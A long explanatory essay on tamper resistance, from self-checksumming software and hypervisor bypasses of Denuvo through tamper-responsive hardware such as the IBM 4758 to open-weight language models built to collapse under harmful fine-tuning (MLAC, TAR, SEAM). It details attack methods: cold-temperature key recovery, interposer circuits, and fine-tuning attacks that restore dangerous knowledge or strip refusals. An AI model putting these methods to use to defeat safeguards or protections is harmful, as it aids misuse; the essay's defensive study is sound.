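To hide the split, the attacker must now make the running copy respond correctly whenever the program rewrites itself. Giffin and colleagues argue that this pushes him towards an emulator, a program that imitates a processor by carrying out each instruction in software. An emulator can easily tell code from data, so it could defeat most checksumming long before 2005. But in a measurement they cite, emulation made a program about 1,800 times slower. At that rate, a game that normally draws 60 frames a second would draw one every 30 seconds.

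This slowdown effectively protects a game. It protects a small tool much less, because a run that normally takes a hundredth of a second would still take only 18 seconds. A patient attacker might also need the emulator only once. Qiu and colleagues located guards from a recording of a single run, and a cracker who removed those guards could then run the program at its normal speed.

Self-modifying code also needs memory that the program can both write to and execute. Wurster and colleagues describe the ideal as code that a program can read and execute but not change, because separating write and execute permissions blocks many attacks that inject code. A vendor who relies on self-modifying code therefore has to give up some ordinary security, or at least ask for an exception.

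Giffin and colleagues themselves call self-checksumming an incomplete solution. Their method protects it against the memory-split attack, which adds almost no overhead, but leaves it open to emulation. This puts self-checksumming roughly where it stood before Wurster and colleagues published. The protection is still useful because emulation imposes a 1,800-fold slowdown on every session in which the attacker relies on it.

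### Designs that avoid the assumption

According to the researchers who devised the attack, a design escapes it if it never treats code as data or if it makes matching the two impractical. Checks on a program's results, rather than its code, seem to escape for the first reason. Programs that keep moving their code and data around, encrypting and decrypting them as they go, escape for the second. Both kinds of protection are usually hard to add to an existing program or slow it down considerably.

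Wurster and colleagues count Aucsmith's design among those their attack defeats, even though its integrity verification kernel constantly decrypts and rearranges itself, which would seem to put it in the second group. The kernel may run as intended, but it has to read the surrounding program as data to compute a signature. The modified operating system gives it the original program to read and runs the altered one, so the kernel verifies a program that is not running.

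Other designs rely on help from outside the program. A vendor could install an operating system extension that checks the program. Wurster and colleagues find this unappealing because such extensions are complex, tied to one platform, and could make the whole machine less stable and secure. The program could instead depend on something the owner does not control, such as a dongle, a remote server or a trusted operating system, but in 2005 few consumers had secure hardware and many computers were not always online. Wurster and colleagues add that, whatever the method, the developer must be able to guarantee that the code executed is identical to the code checked. A dongle that only receives a checksum from the attacker's machine would not provide that guarantee.

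They knew of no alternative that resisted their attack and was as easy to add, as portable and as fast as checksumming. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that whoever controls the machine defeats every check, because it leaves room for slower or more awkward checks inside the program. The claim is strongest against checks that read the program's own code.

### What vendors still sell, and what attackers now put beneath Windows

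Companies still sell checksums as protection. *Code Checksumming*, a page from the security vendor Guardsquare, calls the technique essential for protecting mobile apps. The procedure it describes still compares a hash of the code with a stored one, and it relies on D(*x*) = I(*x*) as much as the 2001 designs did.

Self-checking can still be reasonable. Someone who alters a banking app and passes it to strangers cannot count on them having a modified operating system, so he has to find and remove the checks. The memory split matters when the person running the program is the attacker or is willing to install whatever the attacker provides.

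In 2005, van Oorschot and colleagues predicted that future processors were highly unlikely to drop the distinction between code and data, since it improves both speed and security. They granted that manufacturers could block the attack in some other way, but doubted that all of them would. This forecast does not prove that any particular version of the attack works on a processor sold today.

The history of Denuvo, Irdeto's protection against tampering and copying for PC games, bears on the more general claim. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass* reports that crackers needed about a month to break the first version, launched in 2014. The advantage then shifted several times between Denuvo and the crackers. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two crackers were working on it, and the vast majority of protected games stayed uncracked. Denuvo's layers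 of disguise had protected publishers fairly well by forcing crackers to start again on each game.

In December 2025 a group called MKDev released a different kind of attack, a proof of concept for the game *Persona 5 Royal*. It used a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs beneath the operating system and can control what the operating system and its programs receive from the hardware. MKDev's hypervisor intercepts Denuvo's checks and returns false data, so the game behaves as though the protection were intact. The method defeated Denuvo in *Resident Evil Requiem* within an hour of the game's release. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that conventional cracks could take months of reverse engineering, while the new bypasses appeared within hours. HotHardware's *DRM War Escalates as Hackers Crack Denuvo in All Single-Player Games* cites multiple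 reports that crackers can now defeat Denuvo in every single-player game it protected, except virtual reality games.

This closely resembles the 2005 attack. The attacker takes control of a layer below the program, leaves the checks running, and makes them pass by controlling what they receive. The same method works on one game after another. But these accounts describe feeding the checks false information about the processor and the machine's state, and they do not mention separate copies of the code for reading and for execution. They are therefore good evidence that a hypervisor can make a leading commercial product's checks pass on current PCs, but only indirect evidence that the memory split still works there.

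Tom's Hardware distinguishes such a bypass from a proper crack, which changes the game's own code to remove the protection. A crack takes more work, since a bypass can leave the protection code in the game. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo cracking group DenuvOwO reportedly disbands* describes a crack of *Assassin's Creed Mirage* by the group RUNE. The group removed 200 of Denuvo's virtual machines (interpreters for disguised code) and 261 disguised functions, among much else, and the main program file shrank from 496 to 102 megabytes.

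Bypasses save crackers work but create security and performance problems for the people who run them. Irdeto says users must turn off major Windows security protections and install a hypervisor with more power over the machine than any normal driver. TorrentFreak reports that computers with Intel processors had significant speed and stability problems. FitGirl, a well-known distributor of pirated games, at first refused to carry the bypasses. FitGirl relented after the developers removed some of the riskier requirements, but labels each bypass and promises to replace it with a conventional crack if one appears. Conventional cracking has continued. VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company took legal action against Voices38, a cracker who attacks the protection directly in each game.

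KiriGiri, one of the developers of the bypass, argued that Denuvo could never detect it properly, because Denuvo runs as an ordinary application and the hypervisor sits below Windows. Irdeto promised an answer that would not require moving Denuvo deeper into the system. Observers suggested that Denuvo might look for traces of an unfamiliar hypervisor in the processor's identifying information, or measure delays in its responses. DonanımHaber's *Korsan oyunlara darbe* reports that a new version of Denuvo in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* blocked the usual method, although neither Irdeto nor the game's developer had confirmed this.

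According to GSMinfo's *Microsoft разрабатывает новую систему защиты для Windows 11*, the new version resisted the bypass at first in October 2026, but an improved bypass appeared by the end of the month, and reports of a full crack followed in November. This episode fits Wurster and colleagues' prediction of an arms race that the attacker would usually win.

Even a few weeks of protection can be worth paying for if you publish games. A 2024 University of North Carolina study, cited by Tom's Hardware, found that a cracked game earned about 20 per cent less over its first 12 weeks, after which a crack made almost no difference to revenue. Lawsuits can also delay cracks. DenuvOwO, a group behind the hypervisor bypass, has reportedly disbanded, probably because of Irdeto's legal action against Voices38. But the group used common open-source tools, and Tom's Hardware expects others to reproduce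 its method fairly easily.

Microsoft may give publishers a stronger tool. GSMinfo reports that the company has announced Windows Baseline Protection, due for full release in 2027, which combines eight existing security features into a single result that any program can request. A game could then refuse to run if the owner had switched off the protections that must be off for the bypass to work. Denuvo has not said that it will use the feature. If it does, the game will rely on a report from Windows. The attacker may control the layer beneath Windows, so the check will be reliable only if the hardware stops him from forging that report.

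## The case for hardware that erases its secrets when opened

If a device contains a secret key that an attacker cannot read, it can sign reports that he cannot forge, even if he owns the device. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. To forge a report, the attacker has to extract the secret key, and makers of tamper-responsive hardware try to ensure that the device erases the key before he can.

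Such hardware also takes away the control over the operating system that the memory-split attack depended on. A secure coprocessor is a small computer in a sealed package, with its own processor, memory and operating system, so the owner of the surrounding PC has no page tables to alter. Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, describe the one they designed at IBM, a plug-in card that went on sale in August 1997 and became known as the IBM 4758. One use they discuss is electronic cash. A wallet program has to store a private key and a balance, and an owner who could change the balance could counterfeit money.

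Smith and Weingart wanted the card itself to respond to tampering, at once and without anyone's help. They thought a cheaper package that only showed signs of having been opened was too weak, because a skilled attacker might reassemble the device well enough to fool a trained examiner. The owner, who is best placed to inspect the device, may also be the attacker.

### Inside the IBM 4758

IBM wraps the card's circuit board like a present, in several layers of flexible material. Each layer carries a grid of fine conductors, and a monitoring circuit detects breaks, short circuits, changes in conductivity and accidental contact between layers. The only cable leaves through the folds, since a standard connector would need a hole through the wrapping.

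IBM then embeds the package in a solid potting compound. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the compound physically and chemically, so an attacker has trouble finding them and can hardly cut or dissolve the compound without damaging them. He also has to get through every layer undetected. If he had a one-in-five chance at each of four layers, and the chances were independent, he would succeed about once in 625 attempts.

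The secrets are in static memory, or SRAM, which needs power to hold its contents. A small battery supplies that power when the PC is off. Permanent memory is harder to erase quickly. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, explain that erasing EEPROM, the permanent memory in smartcards, requires a relatively high voltage, so an attacker can prevent erasure by removing that voltage. When broadcasters of early pay-TV services sent signals to switch off channels that subscribers had not paid for, subscribers blocked the voltage the card needed to record the change.

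When the 4758's monitoring circuit detects an intrusion, it connects the memory's power line to ground. It also isolates the memory's other lines so that no current through them can keep it powered. The circuit does this without the processor, because an attack may already have stopped the processor from working properly. The circuit runs on the same battery as the memory, so it stays active when someone unplugs the card.

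The card needs to erase only a small amount of memory. Its programs can encrypt large files, store them in permanent memory or even on the PC's disk, and keep just the key in the battery-backed memory. Erasing the key makes all the files unreadable.

An attacker might try to make the card malfunction without cutting into it, or prepare it so that erasure fails. IBM added protection against several such attempts:

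| Condition | What the attacker might gain | What the card does |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature below a preset level | Memory keeps its contents without power | Erases the secrets |
| Significant ionising radiation | Memory keeps its contents, or circuits misbehave | Erases the secrets |
| Supply voltage above the safe limit | The processor makes errors | Erases the secrets |
| Supply voltage below the working level | The processor makes errors | Holds the processor in reset |
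| Temperature too high for operation | The processor makes errors | Holds the processor in reset, and erases the secrets if the card gets hotter than its storage limit |
| Irregular clock signals from the PC | The processor makes errors | Uses clocks that it generates itself |

Low voltage cannot count as an attack because it occurs every time someone turns off the PC.

Erasing the secrets would be pointless if somebody had already learned them. Each card therefore generates its own pair of keys inside the sealed package, as the last step of manufacture, and releases only the public one. IBM's certification authority signs a certificate for that public key. From then on, a remote user can treat a valid signature from the card as evidence that nobody has opened it.

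The physical design has a good record. The University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* reported no known physical attack on the card, although the title refers to a successful attack of another kind.

### What the highest level of FIPS 140 requires

FIPS 140 is the United States government's standard for devices that handle cryptographic keys. The current version, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), has four security levels. Level 4, the highest, is meant for devices in places with no other physical protection. A Level 4 device must have a complete protective envelope that is very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and it must immediately delete all unencrypted secrets when it detects penetration.

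AMD's *Physical Security* describes what Level 4 requires beyond Level 3. Detection and response must cover the entire enclosure. The device must also have built-in protection against abnormal operating conditions, whereas at Level 3 it can instead pass rigorous tests under those conditions. Level 4 also requires defences against deliberately induced faults.

When Smith and Weingart wrote in 1998, no device had reached Level 4. Their card became the first, as Smith, Perez and colleagues report in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. A certificate is useful evidence because it comes from independent testing, but NIST warns that conformance is "not sufficient to ensure that a particular module is secure". NIST's more modest stated goal is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain.

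### A race against fading memory

Cutting the power does not empty static memory at once. Engineers call the persistence of old contents data remanence, and it makes the whole defence a race. The secret is safe if

detection time + switching time + fading time < reading time

Here the reading time starts when the attacker first disturbs a sensor and ends when he restores power to the memory or reads it some other way. The mesh and potting lengthen it, and grounding the power line makes the switching time very short. The attacker has the most to gain from the fading time, because he may be able to lengthen it.

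Skorobogatov (2002), in *Low temperature data remanence in static RAM*, measured it in eight types of memory chip. He filled each chip with ones or zeros, cut the power, waited, restored the power and counted the bits that had survived. He did this with the power pin connected to ground, as in the 4758, and with the pin left unconnected. The results for four of the chips at room temperature show how much they varied:

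| Chip | Standby current | Retention, pin grounded | Retention, pin unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 1989 | 1 nA | 3.5 seconds | 13.1 seconds |
| Samsung, 2000 | 9 nA | 1.4 seconds | 4.6 seconds |
| Hyundai, 1998 | 384 nA | 0.065 seconds | 0.206 seconds |
| NEC, 1987 | 1,697 nA | 0.012 seconds | 0.037 seconds |

Grounding the pin cut the retention time by about two-thirds in these four chips. The choice of chip mattered far more. The Toshiba kept its data nearly 300 times as long as the NEC. Chips that drew less current generally retained data longer, which is awkward for designers, who want a low current in a memory that must run on a small battery for years.

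The memory also has to lose much of its contents, because an attacker can recover a few lost bits by guessing. Skorobogatov considers a 128-bit key of which 115 bits have survived. An attacker who does not know which 13 are wrong has about 2 × 10¹⁷ possible keys to try, and 10,000 computers each testing a billion keys a second would finish in six hours. If only 103 bits have survived, there are about 2.5 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and trying them all would take about 8,000 years even with a hundred times the computing power. (Skorobogatov gives over a million years, which does not follow from his own figures.) He concludes that at least 20 per cent of the cells must lose their contents before the key is safe.

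Cold makes the memory's contents fade more slowly, so an attacker who chilled a device before opening it could still have time to reconnect the power and read the key after the alarm had gone off and the circuit had grounded the memory. Anderson and Kuhn warned that liquid nitrogen or helium could extend retention to minutes or even hours. In *Hardware Security*, Skorobogatov later summarized his experiments and reported retention of up to ten hours, depending on the temperature.

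A drop in temperature must therefore trigger erasure by itself, before anyone has touched the mesh. The sensor has to act while the memory is still warm enough to lose its contents quickly, because erasure fails once the memory is very cold. Engineers in the 1980s found that retention began to increase at about −20 °C, and many devices used that as their threshold. Skorobogatov found that the rule no longer held. Some chips kept 80 per cent of their data for a minute only at −50 °C or colder, but several kept data dangerously long above −20 °C. An attacker could chill those chips to −15 °C, say, without triggering a sensor set to the old threshold.

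He recommends testing samples of the chips before building them into a device, and using the standby current as a quick check on the others in the batch. Manufacturers don't control retention time, so it differs even between versions of the same chip. The problem persists in newer hardware. Hoque, Halseide and colleagues, in *Data Remanence Vulnerabilities in Commercial SRAM at Low Temperature*, measured almost complete retention for up to 600 milliseconds at −25 °C. An electronic circuit already in place can do a lot in that time, though a person with a drill can't.

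An attacker can also preserve the memory's contents without cooling it. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes the Volt Boot attack, which keeps a memory powered while the rest of the chip shuts down. This is possible because modern chips supply power to their parts through separate networks. In a sealed device, the attacker would first have to reach the memory's power supply, and the 4758 is designed to ground that supply before he can. Memory that holds the same value for a long time may also retain an imprint of it, so the 4758's software periodically inverts the stored bits.

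### Attacks that set off no sensor

An attacker doesn't have to extract the secret before the hardware erases it if he can avoid triggering the erasure. Anderson and Kuhn describe such an attack on the Dallas DS5002FP, a security chip for payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. A European signals security agency had called the chip's family the most secure processors on general sale. The chip stored its program in encrypted form in ordinary memory outside the package. It kept the key in its own battery-powered register, which external alarms could erase through a special pin. One version also had a metal layer over the chip's surface that was meant to destroy the key if anyone tried to remove or pierce the layer.

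Kuhn did not tamper with any of this. The chip decrypted and executed whatever bytes arrived from the outside memory, and it could not check whether they belonged to its real program. He fed it guesses, restarting it more than 300 times a second, and watched for recognisable effects. The chip encrypted its program one byte at a time, so each byte had only 256 possible values, and he could try every combination of two bytes in under four minutes. Once he had worked out enough of the encryption, he gave the chip his own instructions, which made it output its protected memory.

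The attack needed about $300 of equipment in addition to an ordinary PC, and took less than three months in a student laboratory. It revealed all the secrets of some pay-TV systems and broke a code lock that the German government's information security agency had provided as a challenge. The designers had assumed that an attacker would have to get inside the chip. This attack didn't, so the sensors had nothing to detect, even though they may well have worked perfectly.

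In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson showed a similar mistake in the terminals where British shoppers type their PINs. They examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The Ingenico had a switch that detected opening, a mesh against drilling from behind, contacts under the keypad and a second mesh around its potted processor. The Dione had fewer sensors, but its makers potted the keypad and processor together. Both protected the bank's cryptographic keys fairly well.

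The customer's details had much less protection. The wire between the terminal and the customer's card carried the PIN unencrypted, along with enough information to make a counterfeit magnetic-strip card. In both models, an attacker could reach this wire without disturbing a sensor. Drimer and colleagues reached it with a bent paperclip in one model and a needle in the other. For a BBC programme, they repeated the attack on a terminal from a London shop and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN during a transaction.

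Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation, which required a terminal to meet at least one of several criteria. Two of these were that defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal and that inserting a PIN-stealing bug would take more than ten hours. Drimer and colleagues concluded that neither terminal met any of the criteria. They blamed the way the parts fitted together, since most of the individual sensors worked as intended.

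The Cambridge researchers extracted a key from the 4758 in a comparable way, by sending the card a sequence of permitted requests that exploited a flaw in the IBM software that handled keys for banks. The mesh, potting and sensors were irrelevant because the key came out through the cable meant for ordinary use.

Manufacturers sometimes switch off a sensor. Anderson and Kuhn describe a family of smartcard processors with a circuit that detected an unusually slow clock, a sign that someone might be stepping through the program one instruction at a time. But the clock also fluctuated wildly whenever an ordinary card reader powered up a card, which caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the circuit. For similar reasons, many voltage sensors ignored very brief changes, and attackers learned to use changes too brief to trigger them.

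These cases weaken the argument for particular products much more than the argument for sealed hardware. No attacker in them reached a key by cutting through a complete, active mesh. The cases show that the boundary must enclose every place where the secret appears, including the wires that carry it, and that the software inside must not reveal it.

### Moving meshes, radio waves and exposed memory

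A fine mesh is expensive to make, and a patient attacker may learn to bridge its conductors. Götte and Scheuermann's *Can't Touch This* (2021) proposes an inertial security module to avoid both problems. A coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards spins rapidly around the protected computer. An attacker can't work on the mesh while it is moving, and if the attacker slows it down, an accelerometer on the rotating part detects the change and triggers erasure. The module is noisy and its moving parts wear, but building it doesn't require a specialised manufacturer. The evidence so far comes from a prototype.

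In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2022), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues placed radio antennas inside a computer's case and recorded how the signal travelled between them. The signal reflects off everything in the case, so opening the lid or inserting a metal needle changes it. This could protect a whole server without any wrapping. Fans and temperature changes also alter the signal, so the alarm threshold must allow for them, and false alarms are a problem here as they were for smartcard makers.

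Most servers have no such protection, even when their makers sell them as safe from their owners. In confidential computing, a cloud provider rents out processors that encrypt a customer's data in memory, so that the provider supposedly cannot read it. Each processor also holds a key for signing reports on the software it is running. In 2025 three research teams attacked this arrangement with circuits placed between the processor and its memory modules. *Battering RAM* used a circuit costing about $50 to secretly redirect the processor's requests to other memory locations. *WireTap* and *TEE.fail* recorded the encrypted traffic with equipment costing under $1,000. The processors always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, and the researchers used the resulting patterns to recover signing keys, which an attacker can use to forge the reports.

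Intel and AMD made the affected products, and both regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what the products are meant to resist. Like the Dallas chip, the products keep a key inside the processor and encrypted memory outside it. Their encryption is much better, but nothing detects a person who opens the case and adds a circuit. The attacks therefore show the risk of keeping a secret in hardware the owner holds without a tamper-responsive enclosure, and are not evidence against such enclosures.

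### When erasure works

Erasure achieves nothing if the attacker can get the same secret elsewhere. A 4758 generates its private key inside the package, so destroying that copy destroys the key. Anderson and Kuhn observed that most electronic wallet systems of their time stored the same secrets in every retailer's terminal. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of opening a terminal before it erases itself. He will probably fail if only one terminal contains the key, but if 20 contain it, he has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one. If the secret is in a file that anyone can copy, such as an open-weight model, he can make as many attempts as he likes.

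Even a single copy may be hard to destroy completely. Anderson and Kuhn heard of a control device for nuclear weapons that was designed to blow itself up. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the explosion, so the programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

The sensors also need power at all times, including in a warehouse or an attacker's workshop. The 4758 runs the sensors and the memory from one battery, so an attacker who cuts off the sensors' power also cuts off the memory's. Even a brief, authorised gap in protection can expose the keys. The security modules that banks used for PINs were safes with switches on their lids, and Anderson and Kuhn point out that a service engineer could disable the switches on one visit and take the keys on the next. Banks dealt with this by watching the engineers, which doesn't help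 when the attacker owns the device.

Finally, practising the attack has to be expensive. Kuhn could make hundreds of wrong guesses a second on the Dallas chip without penalty. Drimer and colleagues bought their terminals for less than $20 each, and got two of each model, one to take apart and one to attack. An attacker can practise on a 4758 too, but he loses a specialised device with each mistake, and his attack still has to work the first time on the device that holds the key he wants.

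That severity also affects honest owners. Cold storage or a clumsy battery change can make a 4758 erase its secrets, because the card must act before anyone can check whether an apparent attack is real. Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for reviving such cards, but nobody can reliably tell an untouched card that has lost its secrets from one that an attacker has opened, modified and reassembled. The product's support team decided not to offer the procedure.

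## The case for models that collapse when fine-tuned for harm

An open-weight model has no sensors or battery, and erasing one copy would leave the others intact, but its developer chooses which weights to publish. Researchers who build self-destructing models look for weights that work normally until someone fine-tunes them for harm, at which point the training itself damages the model.

If this works, a developer can publish weights without making misuse easy. Henderson and colleagues think it might also protect openness, because regulators may restrict access to open models altogether if people regularly adapt them for harm. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers have a duty under tort law to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer whose safeguards disappear after a few steps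 of fine-tuning may not have met it.

### Leaving the attacker no head start

Henderson and colleagues introduced self-destructing models in a 2022 workshop paper. Their goal, which they call task blocking, is a model that performs normally on the tasks its developer wants but is almost no help to an attacker with a harmful one.

They measure that help by comparing the released model with one of the same design whose weights are random. An attacker trains both on the same *n* examples of the harmful task, trying many training settings on each and keeping the best result:

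head start = best score from the released model − best score from random weights

Suppose an attacker trains on 50 examples and reaches 80 per cent accuracy starting from the released model, but only 65 per cent starting from random weights. The released model gives him a head start of 15 percentage points. With a perfectly blocked model, that head start would be zero or less, so the expensive original training would be worth nothing to him.

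This modest target doesn't require the attacker to fail, since with enough data he might learn the task from random weights. For an attacker with plenty of data, Henderson and colleagues propose measuring the computing power he saves instead, but they leave that case to later work.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), adapts meta-learning, which researchers normally use to find starting weights from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. MLAC instead searches for weights that make one particular task slow to learn.

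Each round of MLAC rehearses an attack:

1. The training program copies the model and trains the copy on the harmful task for *K* steps, as an attacker would.
2. After each step, it measures the copy's loss on other examples of the harmful task.
3. It returns to the original weights and adjusts them so that the next rehearsal will end with a higher harmful loss, while also lowering the loss on the desired task.

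The adjustment in the last step is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of (desired loss − average harmful loss during the rehearsal)

The harmful loss has a minus sign in front of it, so training pushes that loss up. The desired loss is included to stop the program from wrecking the whole network, which would block every task.

The simulated attacker also improves from round to round. MLAC trains the attacker's output layer and learning rate to make the attack as effective as possible, so that the model doesn't learn to resist only weak attacks. If a task has two possible answers, a model can reach a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker could then get perfect results by swapping the answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make the best simple correction to the model's outputs before measuring his loss.

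### Professions without genders

Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on a collection of professional biographies, each labelled with its subject's profession and gender. They wanted a model that could still identify profession but would be hard to train to identify gender. They chose this as a small stand-in for a serious misuse, such as a government using what others write about people to sort them by religion or sexual orientation.

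The original biographies made the harmful task too easy. Even a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90 per cent accuracy from ten examples, so a trained model had hardly any advantage over it that could be removed. The researchers made the task harder by replacing all the pronouns with "they" and "their". They trained BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with MLAC for 50,000 rounds.

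They then acted as the attacker, trying 50 combinations of settings for each attack, including the learning rate and which layers to leave unchanged, and training for up to 1,000 steps. They repeated the search six times with different samples of data. They also chose the settings using the full evaluation set, an advantage a real attacker with little data would not have.

The blocked model gave the attacker almost no head start at any amount of data tested. An older method, adversarial censoring, removes information about gender from the model's present weights but doesn't rehearse further training. It had no apparent effect once the attacker fine-tuned the model. The rehearsal therefore seems essential, although it can be much shorter than the attack. Rehearsals of 16 steps were enough to hold off attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

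The blocked model could still learn to identify professions, and with few examples it did better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. But Henderson and colleagues point out that this comparison favours their method, because MLAC had already trained the model on professions. They did not test whether the model was still easy to adapt to desired tasks it had not seen.

The experiment shows that such weights exist for one pair of tasks in one tiny model, and Henderson and colleagues claim no more than that. They expect attackers to learn to overcome some of these techniques, perhaps by resetting parts of the network, though this would lose some of the benefit of the original training. They also warn against overconfidence and note that a developer has to name each harmful task in advance and collect data for it.

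### Rehearsals for a model with eight billion weights

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the rehearsal method to a modern language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their system, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), was meant to keep attackers from recovering knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

TAR first installs an ordinary safeguard that scrambles the model's internal response to text on the dangerous subject. This safeguard alone does not survive fine-tuning, so TAR then runs 750 rounds of training in which simulated attacks fine-tune the model for 64 steps with various data and learning rates. Calculating exactly how each starting weight affects the result 64 steps later would take far too much computation for a model this size, so TAR computes the gradient at the weights the attack has reached and applies it to the starting weights, as though the attack had merely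 shifted them by a fixed amount.

MLAC's objective caused a problem in the larger model. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss shoot up in the first few steps, but the attacker quickly brought it back down. They switched to maximising entropy. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. If Llama-3 gave each of its 128,256 tokens the same probability, which is equivalent to picking tokens at random, the entropy would be the natural logarithm of 128,256, about 11.76. Maximising entropy at every step of the rehearsal kept the attacker's loss high throughout.

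They tested the result with 26 attacks on biological knowledge and 24 on each of the other subjects, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages of correct answers on multiple-choice tests where random guessing would score 25.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Best rival defence, average after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
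|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyber | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

This is a large improvement on the rival defences, but it lowers the model's general-knowledge score by about ten percentage points for every user, whether or not anyone attacks the model. The defence also failed against some attacks, which the average obscures. Of the 26 attacks on biological knowledge, 18 left the score at 30 per cent or below, but two that trained a small set of added weights, rather than the model's own, raised it to 62 and 68 per cent, close to the undefended model's 70.5.

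TAR's protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer rehearses. One attack, which mixed harmless and harmful training in sequence, brought the biological score back to 58.7 per cent in an early version. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the rehearsals, the score reached only 29.7 per cent. Longer rehearsals also made the protection last longer. An optimist can conclude that developers can increase resistance by using more computing power, but the results also mean that an attack nobody rehearsed may succeed.

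The protection held consistently for 500 fine-tuning steps, but by 1,000 steps the result could depend on the chance order of the attacker's examples. Outside researchers noticed this first, and Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed it after correcting a fault in their own tests.

When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model's general knowledge is also poor. Tamirisa and colleagues did not aim for this but consider it acceptable, since it is up to the attacker to preserve the model's abilities. Honest users can still adapt the model. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent, while its biological score rose by only two points. But these users have to keep the blocked subject out of their data, or they may ruin their own copy. A second version of TAR, meant to preserve refusals of harmful requests, was much less effective. After fine-tuning, attempts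 to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the ordinary model.

### Setting the two gradients against each other

In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue that earlier defences slowed harmful fine-tuning but did not prevent it. Following the gradient on harmful data still moved the model towards the attacker's goal, so he could succeed with a higher learning rate or more examples. The paper's method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning itself damage the model. It uses gradient coupling, which means training the model so that a step that lowers its loss on harmful data raises its loss on benign data.

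SEAM needs a set of harmful requests with harmful answers and a set of ordinary requests with ordinary answers. Call the gradients of the model's loss on these two sets *g*ₐ and *g*ᵦ. Each is a list with one number for every weight, so it has a length and a direction. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos(*g*ₐ, *g*ᵦ) = (*g*ₐ · *g*ᵦ) / (‖*g*ₐ‖ ‖*g*ᵦ‖)

The dot on top means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products, and the bars mean length. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. SEAM adds this cosine to the loss it minimises, so training pushes the cosine towards −1.

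Take a toy model with two weights, a harmful gradient of (1, 0) and a benign gradient of (−0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, so their cosine is 1 × (−0.8) + 0 × 0.6 = −0.8. An attacker with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights against the harmful gradient, by (−0.1, 0). For a small step, the change in each loss is approximately the dot product of its gradient with the movement:

- Harmful loss: 1 × (−0.1) + 0 × 0 = −0.1
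- Benign loss: (−0.8) × (−0.1) + 0.6 × 0 = +0.08

The attacker has improved the model at the harmful task by 0.1 and made it worse at everything else by 0.08. If the cosine had been +0.3, the same step would have lowered the benign loss by 0.03. In general,

change in benign loss ≈ −learning rate × ‖*g*ₐ‖ × ‖*g*ᵦ‖ × cosine

The damage also depends on the lengths of the gradients, which the cosine doesn't measure. If the benign gradient in the example were a tenth as long, the step would raise the benign loss by only 0.008. The calculation is also accurate only near the released weights, where SEAM sets the gradients against each other. The cosine may be different after many steps, so only experiments can show whether the gradients stay opposed long enough to ruin the model.

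### Making the attacker take more steps

If a single step does little damage, SEAM needs the attacker to take many. Its full loss therefore has three terms:

total loss = unlearning loss + α × refusal loss + β × cosine

The unlearning loss is the model's loss on harmful answers with the sign reversed, so minimising it makes the model worse at giving those answers and the attacker starts further from his goal. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term to keep it from overwhelming the other loss terms.

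The refusal loss trains the model to refuse the same harmful requests, using refusals written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also keeps the model usable. Without it, the model scored close to random guessing before anyone had attacked it. SEAM has no term that directly rewards good answers to ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved general ability better.

They also removed the cosine term, and the attacked model kept its general ability. In a related test they kept the term but cut its weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.0001. A strong attack then produced a model with 67.5 per cent harmfulness and 47.3 per cent general ability, which is what an attacker wants. With β anywhere from 0.001 to 1, the same attack destroyed the model. This is good evidence that the coupling causes the collapse and that the developer does not have to set β very precisely.

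### Avoiding the second derivatives

Lowering the cosine requires calculating how the two gradients would change if the weights changed. A gradient is a set of slopes, so this means finding the slopes of those slopes, or second derivatives, one for every pair of weights. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, far too many to compute.

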